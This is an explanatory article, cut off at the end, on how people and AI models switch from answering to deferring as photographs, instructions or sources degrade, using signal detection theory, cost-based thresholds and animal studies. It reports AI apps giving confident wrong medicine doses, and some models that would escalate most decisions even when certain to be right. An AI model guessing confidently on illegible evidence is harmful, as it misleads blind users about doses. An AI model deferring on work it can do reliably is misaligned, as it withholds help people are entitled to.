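# When people and AI models stop answering and defer as information gets worse

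## What it means to switch from acting to deferring

A person or AI model that has to answer a question with imperfect information can act on that information or defer, which means declining to act yet or to act alone. When the information is good, nearly all of them act. As an image blurs, an instruction loses detail or two sources start to contradict each other, most people and models eventually begin to defer, though not all at the same point. Perception psychologists have had the mathematics for such decisions since the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to language models.

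Suppose a blind person photographs a box of tablets and asks a phone app for the dose. The app correctly reads 200 mg from a sharp photograph. In a slightly blurred one, the first digit might be a 1 or a 2. In a third, the number is a grey smear. At some point as the photographs get worse, the app should stop naming a dose and defer.

Real apps do not reliably stop answering when information is poor. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected their photographs and conversations for two weeks. Participants asked 549 questions that the photographs contained enough evidence to answer. The app gave false information in reply to 22.2% of these questions and abstained on 10.8%. Some errors confused 100 mg with 200 mg. When print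 was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway.

### Acting, deferring and the ways information gets worse

An agent acts, or commits, when it gives a definite answer or carries out the task with the information it has. It can defer in three ways. It can abstain, as in "I cannot read the dose". It can ask a clarifying question or request better evidence. For example, participants in the diary study wanted the app to tell them that a receipt was upside down and how to retake the picture. It can also escalate by handing the decision to a human or a more capable system. Users of these apps escalate too. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, some of whom had received wrong medicine names from an app. One became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and phoned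 the pharmacy.

Deferral, in the sense used here, depends on how much the agent can know from the information it has, so refusals made for other reasons don't count. Most of the abstentions that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted on text-reading questions happened because the model treated the content as sensitive, and it might have refused even with a sharp photograph of the same text. A raw count of unhelpful replies therefore overstates deferral.

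Degradation is the loss of usable information, and severity is how much is lost. Blur and noise remove detail, while bad framing removes whole parts, such as the half of a label that gives the dose. Garg and colleagues measured how blur and bad framing affect recognition, using photographs of household products that blind people had taken. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, identified 98.5% of products in clean photographs, 78.3% in blurred ones and 71.1% in those that were both blurred and badly framed. The prompt discouraged vague language, so these figures measure how fast the model's ability falls, not when it would choose to defer.

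Ambiguous text may be fully legible and still have two readings, such as "take one in the morning" on a box that holds two kinds of tablet. In a conflict, the sources disagree, as when a pharmacist's sticker reading 100 mg is placed above a printed 200 mg. A steadier hand fixes blur and stepping back fixes bad framing, but another photograph won't show which number the doctor meant, so somebody has to ask.

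Conflict can also have degrees. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts the video, sound or text of an item and measures severity by the number of corrupted sources. Its human annotators set the target abstention rate close to zero with up to two corrupted sources, since one intact source is enough to answer from, and close to 100% with all three corrupted.

### The deferral curve

A curve of how often an agent defers at each level of severity shows its switch from acting to deferring. For a sensible agent, the curve rises from low to high as severity increases. The switch point is the severity at which the curve passes 50%, and the slope there shows how sharp the change is. One agent might go from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing within a single step of blur, while another with the same switch point defers on some clear labels and names a dose for some that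 are too blurred to read. The annotators' targets for conflicting sources form an almost vertical step between severity levels two and three.

To draw the curve, an experimenter needs to show the same cases at every severity and offer a real option to defer. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, did this for AI models that interpret medical images. They added noise or blur in levels numbered 0 to 14, from a clean image to a black one, and at each level asked the question once with an "I don't know" option and once without. The levels are ordinal, so level 6 is worse than level 5 but not by a fixed amount, and level 6 of noise does not correspond to level 6 of blur. Switch points on this scale can show which of two agents that saw the same images tolerates more degradation, but not how much more. Physical units, such as the width of the blur in pixels, are easier to compare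 across studies, although the same blur can make small print unreadable while leaving large print legible.

Sometimes the data contain no switch point. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether using a certain tool was wise in a described situation, varying the strength of the evidence for and against it. Of the 21 models whose results they considered well determined, 9 chose to act in fewer than half of the cases even with the best evidence. For those 9, the reported 50% points are extrapolated from the fitted curves beyond the observed data. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) fits similar curves against a model's confidence and warns that the 50% crossing cannot be interpreted when the slope is near zero. A nearly flat curve shows no clear switch at any particular point, so a switch point needs to be reported with the slope of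 its curve.

### The switch point is not the confidence threshold

A switch point is a level on the severity scale. The confidence threshold is the estimated probability of being right below which an agent defers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a research paper from OpenAI, applies this idea to exam-style scoring. If the instructions state a threshold t and the penalty for errors matches it, an answer has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when its probability of being right exceeds t. Where the threshold should be depends on how harmful errors and deferrals are.

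People often confuse the two notions, and an invented example shows how they differ. In it, a person and a model read labels at five levels of blur. Both are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their actual chance of being right, and both defer when that chance is below 0.75.

| Severity | Person's chance of being right | Person | Model's chance of being right | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
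| 1 | 0.98 | acts | 0.97 | acts |
| 2 | 0.95 | acts | 0.85 | acts |
| 3 | 0.85 | acts | 0.60 | defers |
| 4 | 0.60 | defers | 0.40 | defers |
| 5 | 0.40 | defers | 0.30 | defers |

The person's chance of being right falls from 0.85 to 0.60 between levels 3 and 4. By linear interpolation, it reaches 0.75 at level 3.4, where the person switches to deferring. The model's chance makes the same drop between levels 2 and 3, so it switches at level 2.4. Both switch at the same 0.75 threshold, so the model is no more cautious than the person. It switches a full level earlier because it reads blurred print less well, which an observer couldn't tell from the switch points alone.

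If the model had to switch where the person does, at level 3.4, its chance of being right there would be 0.52, so it would be naming doses at little better than even odds. Matching the switch point would therefore lower its threshold from 0.75 to 0.52. The gap in ability between the person and the model is realistic enough. Garg and colleagues kept only photographs that at least three of five crowdworkers had felt able to caption, and GPT-4.1 still failed on a quarter of the low-quality ones. This comparison is suggestive at best, because feeling able to write a caption is a weaker standard than identifying the product correctly.

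In the example, each agent switches all at once. Measured curves are smoother, partly because cases at the same severity differ (some boxes have large print) and partly because the decision itself is noisy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated the second effect for GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They calculated the model's confidence from its output probabilities and then calibrated it. The model abstained half of the time when its confidence was about 77%. Their estimates imply that the chance of abstaining would fall gradually, from about 75% at a confidence of 55% to about 25% at a confidence of 99%. The questions had not been degraded, so GPT-4o had a confidence threshold in this experiment but no switch point. The prompt also told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, which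 probably contributed to the 77% threshold.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured a comparable quantity for eight models that could either act on a prediction or escalate it to a human. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on that kind of case, and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. This accuracy ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two other models, so the fitted line implies that those two would escalate most decisions even when certain to be right.

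### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if, out of every 100 labels it reads with 80% confidence, it reads about 80 correctly. Suppose the model in the table is overconfident by 0.10. Its confidence is 0.95 at level 2 and 0.70 at level 3, so it now falls to 0.75 at level 2.8, where the model's true chance of being right is 0.65. The model still defers when its confidence is below 0.75, but that now means it defers when its true chance of being right is below 0.65. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias in confidence lowers the effective threshold by exactly the size of the bias if the agent is overconfident, and raises it by the same amount if the agent is underconfident.

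An agent may switch late because it is good at the task, because it overrates itself, or because it has a low threshold for acting. The deferral curve alone cannot distinguish these causes. Distinguishing them also requires knowing how often the agent is right at each severity and how confident it is.

To defer well, an agent needs discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. An agent that reads 70% of labels correctly and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which labels to pass on. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is pure chance and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4o scored 0.90 in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Their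 calibration step rescaled the model's confidence values without changing their order, so this score stayed the same. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the mathematics from the 1960s, makes a related split for the decision to act. Sort the labels into those on which an agent should act (legible) and those on which it should defer (illegible). Let H be the share of the first group on which it acts and F the share of the second. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, the two quantities are

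d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, is how well the agent tells the two groups apart. The criterion, c, is its general leaning: positive for an agent that leans towards deferring, negative for one that leans towards acting. Four invented agents, with rounded values:

| Agent | Acts on legible labels | Acts on illegible labels | d′ | c | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
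| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 | 74% |
| C | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 74% |
| D | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |

B and C have the same score and opposite faults. B would gain ten points by acting more readily and C by acting less, and neither would need to see any better. D has no leaning to correct and can improve only by telling legible from illegible more reliably. (If a wrong dose is much worse than a missing one, B's leaning may be the right one, whatever the average comes to.)

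Dong and colleagues point to a real pair of models much like B and C. On When2Call, which tests how well a model decides when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

The measured criterion depends on the mix of examples in the test, so the same agent can look cautious on a set full of borderline cases and bold on another. Dong and colleagues therefore built their graded scale of evidence, with zero fixed at the point where acting stops being worthwhile, and fitted each model's rate of acting against it. The slope of that curve corresponds to sensitivity (d′), and the point where it crosses 50% corresponds to the criterion (c). In their data, the crossing point tracks the criterion divided by the sensitivity almost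 perfectly, so a model with a mild leaning and poor sensitivity can cross very far from zero. This is another reason not to treat the 50% point as a pure measure of caution.

### Why the switch can be an alignment target

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, could plausibly aim at the switch from acting to deferring, because accuracy scores do not show this behaviour. A post that accompanied the research paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. One, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it was wrong nearly three times as often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports two models with the same accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B and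 Gemma-2-9B. Both got 38.80% right, but they hallucinated 30.00% and 58.67% of answers respectively, and abstained on the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that headline accuracy figures reward this sort of guessing. Among the newest models, the most accurate is still not the one that hallucinates least. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

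Training can also move the trait. Dong and colleagues copied each of four models, shifted the copy's internal activations towards acting, and trained the original to imitate the copy. All four models became more inclined to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. For Qwen3-8B, the 50% point moved from +2.33 to −2.11 on a scale from −3 to +3. Much of this was a new preference for the word Yes, since most of the shift reversed when the researchers reworded the question so that No meant acting. But the models also became more inclined to act on tests without yes-or-no answers, which a preference for Yes would not fully explain.

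Ordinary training also moves the switch point, perhaps without anyone intending it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports one comparison in which abstention fell from 72% at a mid-training checkpoint to 10% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. The comparison is rough because nearly all of the earlier checkpoint's responses broke off before they were complete. In the published specification for its models, OpenAI prefers expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification to giving confident information that may be wrong. How far developers should push models in that direction depends on how much worse an error is than a deferral.

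## Where the costs of errors and of help put the threshold

In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, introduced the idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining. In the modern form of Chow's rule, given in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), a machine should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − λ. The rule's only parameter, λ, is the penalty for declining when a wrong answer has a penalty of 1.

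For a yes-or-no question, this means the machine declines when the probability of yes falls in a middle range. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is 0.2. The machine should say yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.2, and decline in between. Estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes, so the machine doesn't need exact probabilities. An error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a boundary.

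### From costs to a threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same threshold for a model that can escalate to a human. Let p be the agent's probability of being right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the smaller cost of deferring, which is mainly the human's time. Right actions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while deferring always costs c_l. Deferring is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

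p < 1 − c_l/c_w = 1 − 1/R,

where R is the cost ratio, c_w divided by c_l. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both costs changes nothing.

If a call to the pharmacist costs 1 unit and a wrong dose costs 4, R is 4 and the threshold is 0.75. A cost of 4 is far too low for real medicine, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. When the app has a 60% chance of being right, acting costs 1.6 on average, so calling saves 0.6. At 85%, acting costs 0.6, so calling wastes 0.4. At 75%, both options cost 1. An exam that gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong answer also has R = 4, because a wrong answer scores four points less than a right one and "I don't know" scores one point less.

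In the earlier example, the person and the model reading blurred labels both had a threshold of 0.75, so they behaved as if R were 4. Other values of R would move their switch points as follows.

| R | Threshold | Person's switch point | Model's switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

When errors are more serious, both switch to deferring earlier, and the gap between them stays at about one level. A blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so under the rule a calibrated agent with R below 2 should never defer, however bad the image is, and its flat deferral curve would be correct.

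### What miscalibration costs

In the earlier example, 10 points of overconfidence lowered the effective threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. With R = 4, an agent with this bias acts when its chance of being right is between 0.65 and 0.75, although it should defer. Acting on these cases costs between 1 and 1.4 units on average, while deferring costs 1. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points defers on cases up to 0.85, at a cost of 1 unit each, when acting would cost as little as 0.6 on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

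These losses are modest because R is small. With R = 50, the threshold is 0.98, and an agent that is overconfident by 10 points acts once its true chance of being right reaches 0.88. Acting at that point loses 6 units on average, compared with 1 for deferring. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points never has confidence above 0.90, so it always defers. Agents therefore need much better calibration when the stakes are high.

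*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a general limit on how much a small model loses by misjudging its chances of success when it can hand its task to a larger model. If the small model uses the threshold at which finishing the task and escalating cost the same, its average excess cost is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between its estimated and true chances of success. Shaikh also simulated the most damaging kind of miscalibration, in which some tasks that the small model will fail produce the same signals as tasks it will solve. As the share of these misleading cases rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the model needed more help.

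### When the helper can be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the human prefers, so their human is never wrong. Somebody squinting at a grey smear can be. Let q be the helper's probability of being right. Deferring now costs c_l plus a possible error by the helper, which comes to c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. Comparing this with the cost of acting gives a new rule, which Shaikh derives for the last moment before the small model has to answer:

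defer when p < q − c_l/c_w.

For q = 0.9 and R = 4, the threshold is 0.65. The overconfident agent above had the same effective threshold by mistake, but here it is the best policy. If we know only that an agent acts when its true chance of being right is 70%, we cannot tell whether it is overconfident or correctly expects little from the helper.

The same rule can be written as q − p > 1/R, which is often easier to use. The helper has to be more accurate than the agent by more than 1/R, which is 25 percentage points when R = 4. Suppose the model in the running example can send its blurred photograph to the person, who sees the same image and has to name a dose.

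| Severity | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance | Gain from escalating | Escalate at R = 4? | Escalate at R = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | breaks even | yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | no | no |

With an infallible helper and R = 4, the model should have deferred from level 2.4 onwards. With this fallible helper, escalating at best breaks even at R = 4. At R = 8, escalating is worthwhile at levels 3 and 4 but not at level 5, where the person can hardly read the label either. The escalation curve would then rise and fall, so a single switch point would describe it badly.

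The model still need not name a dose at level 5, because it can abstain. Abstaining cannot produce a wrong answer, so the original threshold, 1 − 1/R, applies, with c_l as the cost of going without an answer. Escalation can also be worthwhile at level 5 if the helper has better information than the photograph. A pharmacist with the prescription on file might be right 99% of the time at every level of blur, which would put the threshold at 0.74.

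In experiments, too, help is worth less when the helper is weak or fails on the same cases. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that choose commands in a game and can pass their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. One fast model had been trained on the task and was better at it than the reasoning model, and no rate of deferral improved its accuracy. Shaikh paired a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller one had failed, or 56%. This implies that it solved about 96% of the tasks the smaller model could already do. A helper's average accuracy therefore overestimates q, because an agent defers mostly on hard cases, which tend to be hard for the helper as well.

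A helper's q can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a helper's q fell by 11 points, the agent's threshold should fall by 11 points too. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the helper's recent results and adjusts how readily it defers. It outperformed systems that assume a constant q in tests with simulated helpers whose accuracy drifted. In real use, it would learn about the helper only from deferred cases whose answers somebody later checked.

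Sometimes a model does better to ask a person for information than to hand over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible diagnoses. The model has a patient's vital signs, which narrow the diagnosis down to two. The doctor knows the patient's medical history, which narrows it down to a different two. Each is right half of the time, and no policy for choosing which of them decides can do better, because whichever one decides lacks the other's information. If the model instead asks the doctor for the history and combines it with the vital signs, it is right every time.

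### Deferring to somebody who knows what they want

A result in AI safety theory looks much more favourable to deferring. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that tries to do what a human wants but has to learn her wishes from her choices. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then allows or stops the plan. They prove that deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain about her wishes.

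Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average. A rational human allows only good plans, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, which is still better than acting. If she is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting. If the robot already knows the plan is worth +10, deferring to a human who is wrong 20% of the time reduces the expected value from 10 to 8.

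The theorem has the same pattern. When the human is boundedly rational, here meaning she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options, a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to her. An uncertain robot should defer only if her knowledge outweighs her mistakes. If messages have a cost, a robot with no uncertainty should not defer even to a perfectly rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build robots that make only a single best guess about what people want, because such robots have no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot of that kind never deferred.

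In the theorem, the human knows her own preferences and the robot can only infer them. The theorem therefore supports deferring to her when an instruction is ambiguous. It gives little reason to ask a user what a blurred photograph says, because the user has no similar advantage in reading the label.

### Getting more information first

An agent can often get better evidence before it decides. The value of information, a concept decision theorists developed in the 1960s, measures how much that evidence is worth. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from their work on tool calls, applies the concept to a language model that can ask its user questions. The model estimates how good its best action is given its present beliefs. It then estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer to a question, and averages these estimates, weighted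 by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average minus the first estimate. The model should ask if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise act.

In the earlier example, the app has a 60% chance of being right and R = 4. Without a new photograph, its best option is to call the pharmacist, at a cost of 1, assuming the pharmacist is always right. A new photograph has an 80% chance of being sharp enough to settle the dose, and if it isn't, the app will call the pharmacist. The expected cost after the photograph is therefore 0.2, so the photograph is worth 0.8, and the app should request it if taking it costs the user less than that. A new photograph of the label with the contradictory sticker is worth 0, even at the same 60% confidence, because information has value only if it could change what the agent does.

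A threshold based on confidence alone also doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses worth 10. At the same confidence, asking a question can be worth ten times as much for a diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method reached a utility of 14.14, while the best fixed confidence threshold reached 11.49. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useless separately but decisive together. It also uses the language model's probabilities, so it inherits any miscalibration in them.

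Doctors have used a version of this calculation for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease at which a doctor's best choice changes. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test before deciding whether to treat.

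In an invented example, treatment helps a sick patient by 3 units and harms a healthy one by 1 unit. Without a test, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease, P, is above 25%, because that is when 3P > 1 − P. Now add a test that is right for 90% of sick and 90% of healthy patients, and let T be the test's own cost or risk. Testing and then treating only the positives gains 2.7P − 0.1(1 − P) − T. The testing threshold is the P at which this equals 0, the value of doing nothing. The test-treatment threshold is the P at which it equals 3P − (1 − P), the value of treating everyone.

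| Cost of the test (T) | Do neither below | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 25% | 25% |

The band in which the test is worth using narrows as the test's cost rises, and disappears when the cost reaches 0.60. The band in Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions depends only on a fixed penalty for declining, but this one also depends on how good the test is. This band is lopsided because missing a disease is worse here than treating a healthy patient.

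The calculation assumes that a test gives a fixed yes or no result. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, notes that many tests return a number or a grade, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes the test look less useful than it is, so doctors who follow the standard thresholds test too little. Similarly, an AI system that expects only a yes or no from its helper will underrate a helper who can reply "probably 200 mg, but check the leaflet".

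### Deferring now or waiting

An agent can also postpone deciding whether to defer while it works on a problem. Shaikh treats this as an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing when to stop collecting evidence and act. At every step, the small model updates its estimated chance of success from signals such as how spread out its next-word probabilities are. It then either continues, with a small penalty per step, or permanently hands the task to the larger model.

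A simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone, ignoring the option to continue for one more step and escalate later if things look worse. The optimal policy includes that option, and Shaikh calculates it backwards from the last step. At that step, the model has to answer or escalate, so the best choice is easy to find. For the step before, Shaikh compares the cost of escalating with the average cost of the best choice one step later, and so on back to the beginning.

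In the simulation, tasks had 40 steps and the larger model was right 90% of the time. An error cost 1, escalation cost 0.15 and each step cost 0.002. The optimal policy's threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 before the last step, where it is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. A model that estimates a 10% chance of success halfway through should therefore keep going, because another step adds very little cost and may change the estimate. The simple rule's threshold starts at 0.83. The simulated model solved 60% of tasks, so its estimate started at 0.60, and the simple rule escalated 62% of tasks after a single word fragment. The rule was less accurate than the optimal policy (93.4% against 96.0%) and had a higher computing cost.

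The value of waiting depends on the cost of each step and on how much the evidence improves. When Shaikh raised the cost of a step tenfold, the optimal policy was to escalate almost at once, whatever the estimate. In the test with real coding models, the small model's estimate separated future successes from failures no better than chance at the start (a discrimination score of 0.51) and moderately well by the end (0.76). That test used a constant threshold, so the advantage of a changing threshold has so far appeared only in simulation. For an app that reads labels, waiting is worthwhile when the camera is live and the next frame may be sharper, but with a single stored photograph it only allows more processing of the same pixels.

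### When the assumptions fail

All these rules require costs that are often unknown. If the cost of a mistake varies, the threshold depends on the average. Suppose that nine in ten wrong answers each cost as much as 2 deferrals and the tenth costs as much as 200. Using the typical mistake gives R = 2 and a threshold of 0.50, but the average cost is 21.8 deferrals, which gives a threshold of 0.95. Rare disasters can therefore largely determine the threshold, and their costs are the hardest to estimate.

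One way round this is to limit errors instead of setting a penalty for each deferral. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe a model in which the system guarantees a maximum average loss on the cases it answers. Pugnana and colleagues instead limit how often the system may ask for help, which suits an emergency department where doctors are already overloaded. The system should then ask about the cases in which help is expected to improve the answer most. Either limit still implies how bad an error is relative to a deferral, and that ratio changes with the mix of cases. If users start taking sharper photographs, a system that is allowed 5% errors can guess on some blurred labels it used to decline, even though a wrong dose is as harmful as before.

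People may also disagree about the costs, because different people bear them. The user spends a minute on a new photograph, the company pays for the support desk and the patient takes the tablets. A company that counts mainly its own staff costs will choose a lower R than the patient would. The bias can also go the other way. Benavoli and colleagues remark that companies that charge per use earn more when people interact with the system more often.

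Some costs may not fit on a single scale. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people often have several aims that they cannot trade off precisely, and that forcing them to choose produces answers that look random. They propose giving shutdown instructions a strict priority that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh. Giving the same priority to avoiding ordinary mistakes would make R infinite and the threshold 1, so an agent that is never quite certain would never act. Strict priority therefore suits a few fixed commands better than ordinary judgments, such as whether a smudge is a 1 or a 2.

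The assumption that probabilities are calibrated is least likely to hold when information gets worse. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases, which fall between two known answers, from novel ones, which resemble little in the training data. A slightly blurred digit may only be ambiguous, but a heavily blurred photograph can be both. The model's confidence may then stay high while its accuracy falls sharply. If so, the model becomes more overconfident as blur increases, and no constant correction to the threshold will make it defer at the right level of blur. Correcting the threshold then requires measuring calibration separately at each level.

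How bad an error is depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an uncorrected mistake is as bad as 40 deferrals and one caught in time is as bad as 2. If users catch 95% of mistakes, the average mistake is as bad as 3.9 deferrals and the threshold is 0.74. If they catch only half, the average is 21 and the threshold is 0.95. The same app should therefore be much more cautious with a blind user who cannot check the box than with a sighted one who can. Deferring can also do lasting harm. If the pharmacy is closed until morning and a missed dose would be as bad as a wrong one, R is 1, the threshold is 0 and the app should give its best guess.

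## Where people switch, in the laboratory and at work

Psychophysics measures how a subject's responses change as an experimenter varies a physical stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone. Its classic experiments require an answer on every trial. In the 1990s, psychologists who study animals began to let their subjects decline a trial, because a dolphin or a monkey cannot rate its confidence in words. The rate of declining at each level of difficulty gives a deferral curve. Experimenters also set the rewards, so they can calculate where the threshold should be. Outside the laboratory, fingerprint examiners and pilots must find their own switch points, usually without anyone telling them R.

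### Declining the hard trials

In 1995, researchers asked a bottlenose dolphin and human volunteers to judge whether tones were high or low. A third response let them skip a trial and move to an easier one. People used it sparingly, mostly for tones so close to the boundary between high and low that they could hardly classify them, and the dolphin did almost the same.

*Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes similar behavior in monkeys classifying brightnesses, line lengths or the sizes of circles. The monkeys make most of their errors near the boundary between the two categories. When a third response lets them skip a trial without reward or punishment, they use it on those same stimuli. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* describes a version of this task that researchers have since run with both animals and people. The subject sees a box filled with pixels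 and answers "sparse", "dense" or "uncertain".

Skipping peaks at the boundary line length and falls off on either side. Very short and very long lines are both easy, so severity in this task is closeness to the boundary. Skipping rises steadily with closeness, so this is still a deferral curve of the usual kind.

Kiani and Shadlen (2009) replaced the skip response with a bet. Their monkeys watched a patch of randomly moving dots and judged whether the overall motion was to the left or right. A trial was harder when fewer of the dots moved together or when the monkey saw them for less time. According to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, a correct answer earned a large drop of juice, and a wrong one brought no juice and a short timeout. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had vanished, and choosing it always earned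 a smaller drop. The monkey could not know in advance whether this sure bet would be available, so it had to work out the direction every time.

The best policy depends on the size of the sure reward. Let the large drop be worth 1 and the sure drop s, and ignore the timeout. A monkey with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering, so it should take the sure bet when p is below s. This matches the earlier rule: compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 and deferring loses 1 − s, so the threshold 1 − 1/R equals s. If the sure drop is worth 0.8, R is 5 and the threshold is 0.8. If it is worth less than 0.5, R is below 2 and the sure bet is never worth taking.

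The monkeys took the sure bet most often when the motion was weak and brief. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, which reports a later experiment, plots the share of sure bets against motion strength for 9,912 trials with two monkeys. The horizontal axis is in physical units, the percentage of dots moving together.

### Uncertainty or learned avoidance

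A monkey may decline hard trials without knowing that it is unsure. Lines of medium length have earned it few rewards, so it may simply have learned to avoid them. Training gives it plenty of opportunity to learn this, since according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they begin to use the opt-out response strategically.

J. David Smith and colleagues tested this explanation in 2006 by holding back feedback until the end of each block of trials, so that subjects could not tell which stimulus had led to which outcome. People still declined the hard trials, and so did one of the two monkeys. This is good evidence that a monkey can do it, but we can infer little about monkeys in general from two animals.

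The sure-bet experiment answers the objection differently. With equally strong motion, Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys judged the direction more accurately when they had turned down a sure bet than when none was available. An aversion to weak motion cannot explain this, because the motion was the same. The monkeys must have used something that varied between trials with the same stimulus, presumably how strong the evidence seemed on each trial. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex that could plausibly provide this signal. Their firing builds up while the dots move, and builds up more when the motion is stronger.

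None of this proves that animals are conscious of doubt, since the artificial neural network in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* learned the dot task and also took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. The dispute matters in practice because a subject that has only learned which stimuli to avoid will not defer sensibly on a new kind of stimulus, while one that monitors the strength of its own evidence might.

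Apes have shown something like uncertainty even when they had no opt-out response. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* summarises a study by Suda and Call in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans hesitated on problems of intermediate difficulty. They responded fairly quickly to very easy problems and to very hard ones, which they nearly always got wrong. Hesitation is therefore a poor substitute for a deferral curve, because it disappears on the hardest problems, where deferring would help most.

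### How far people follow the payoffs

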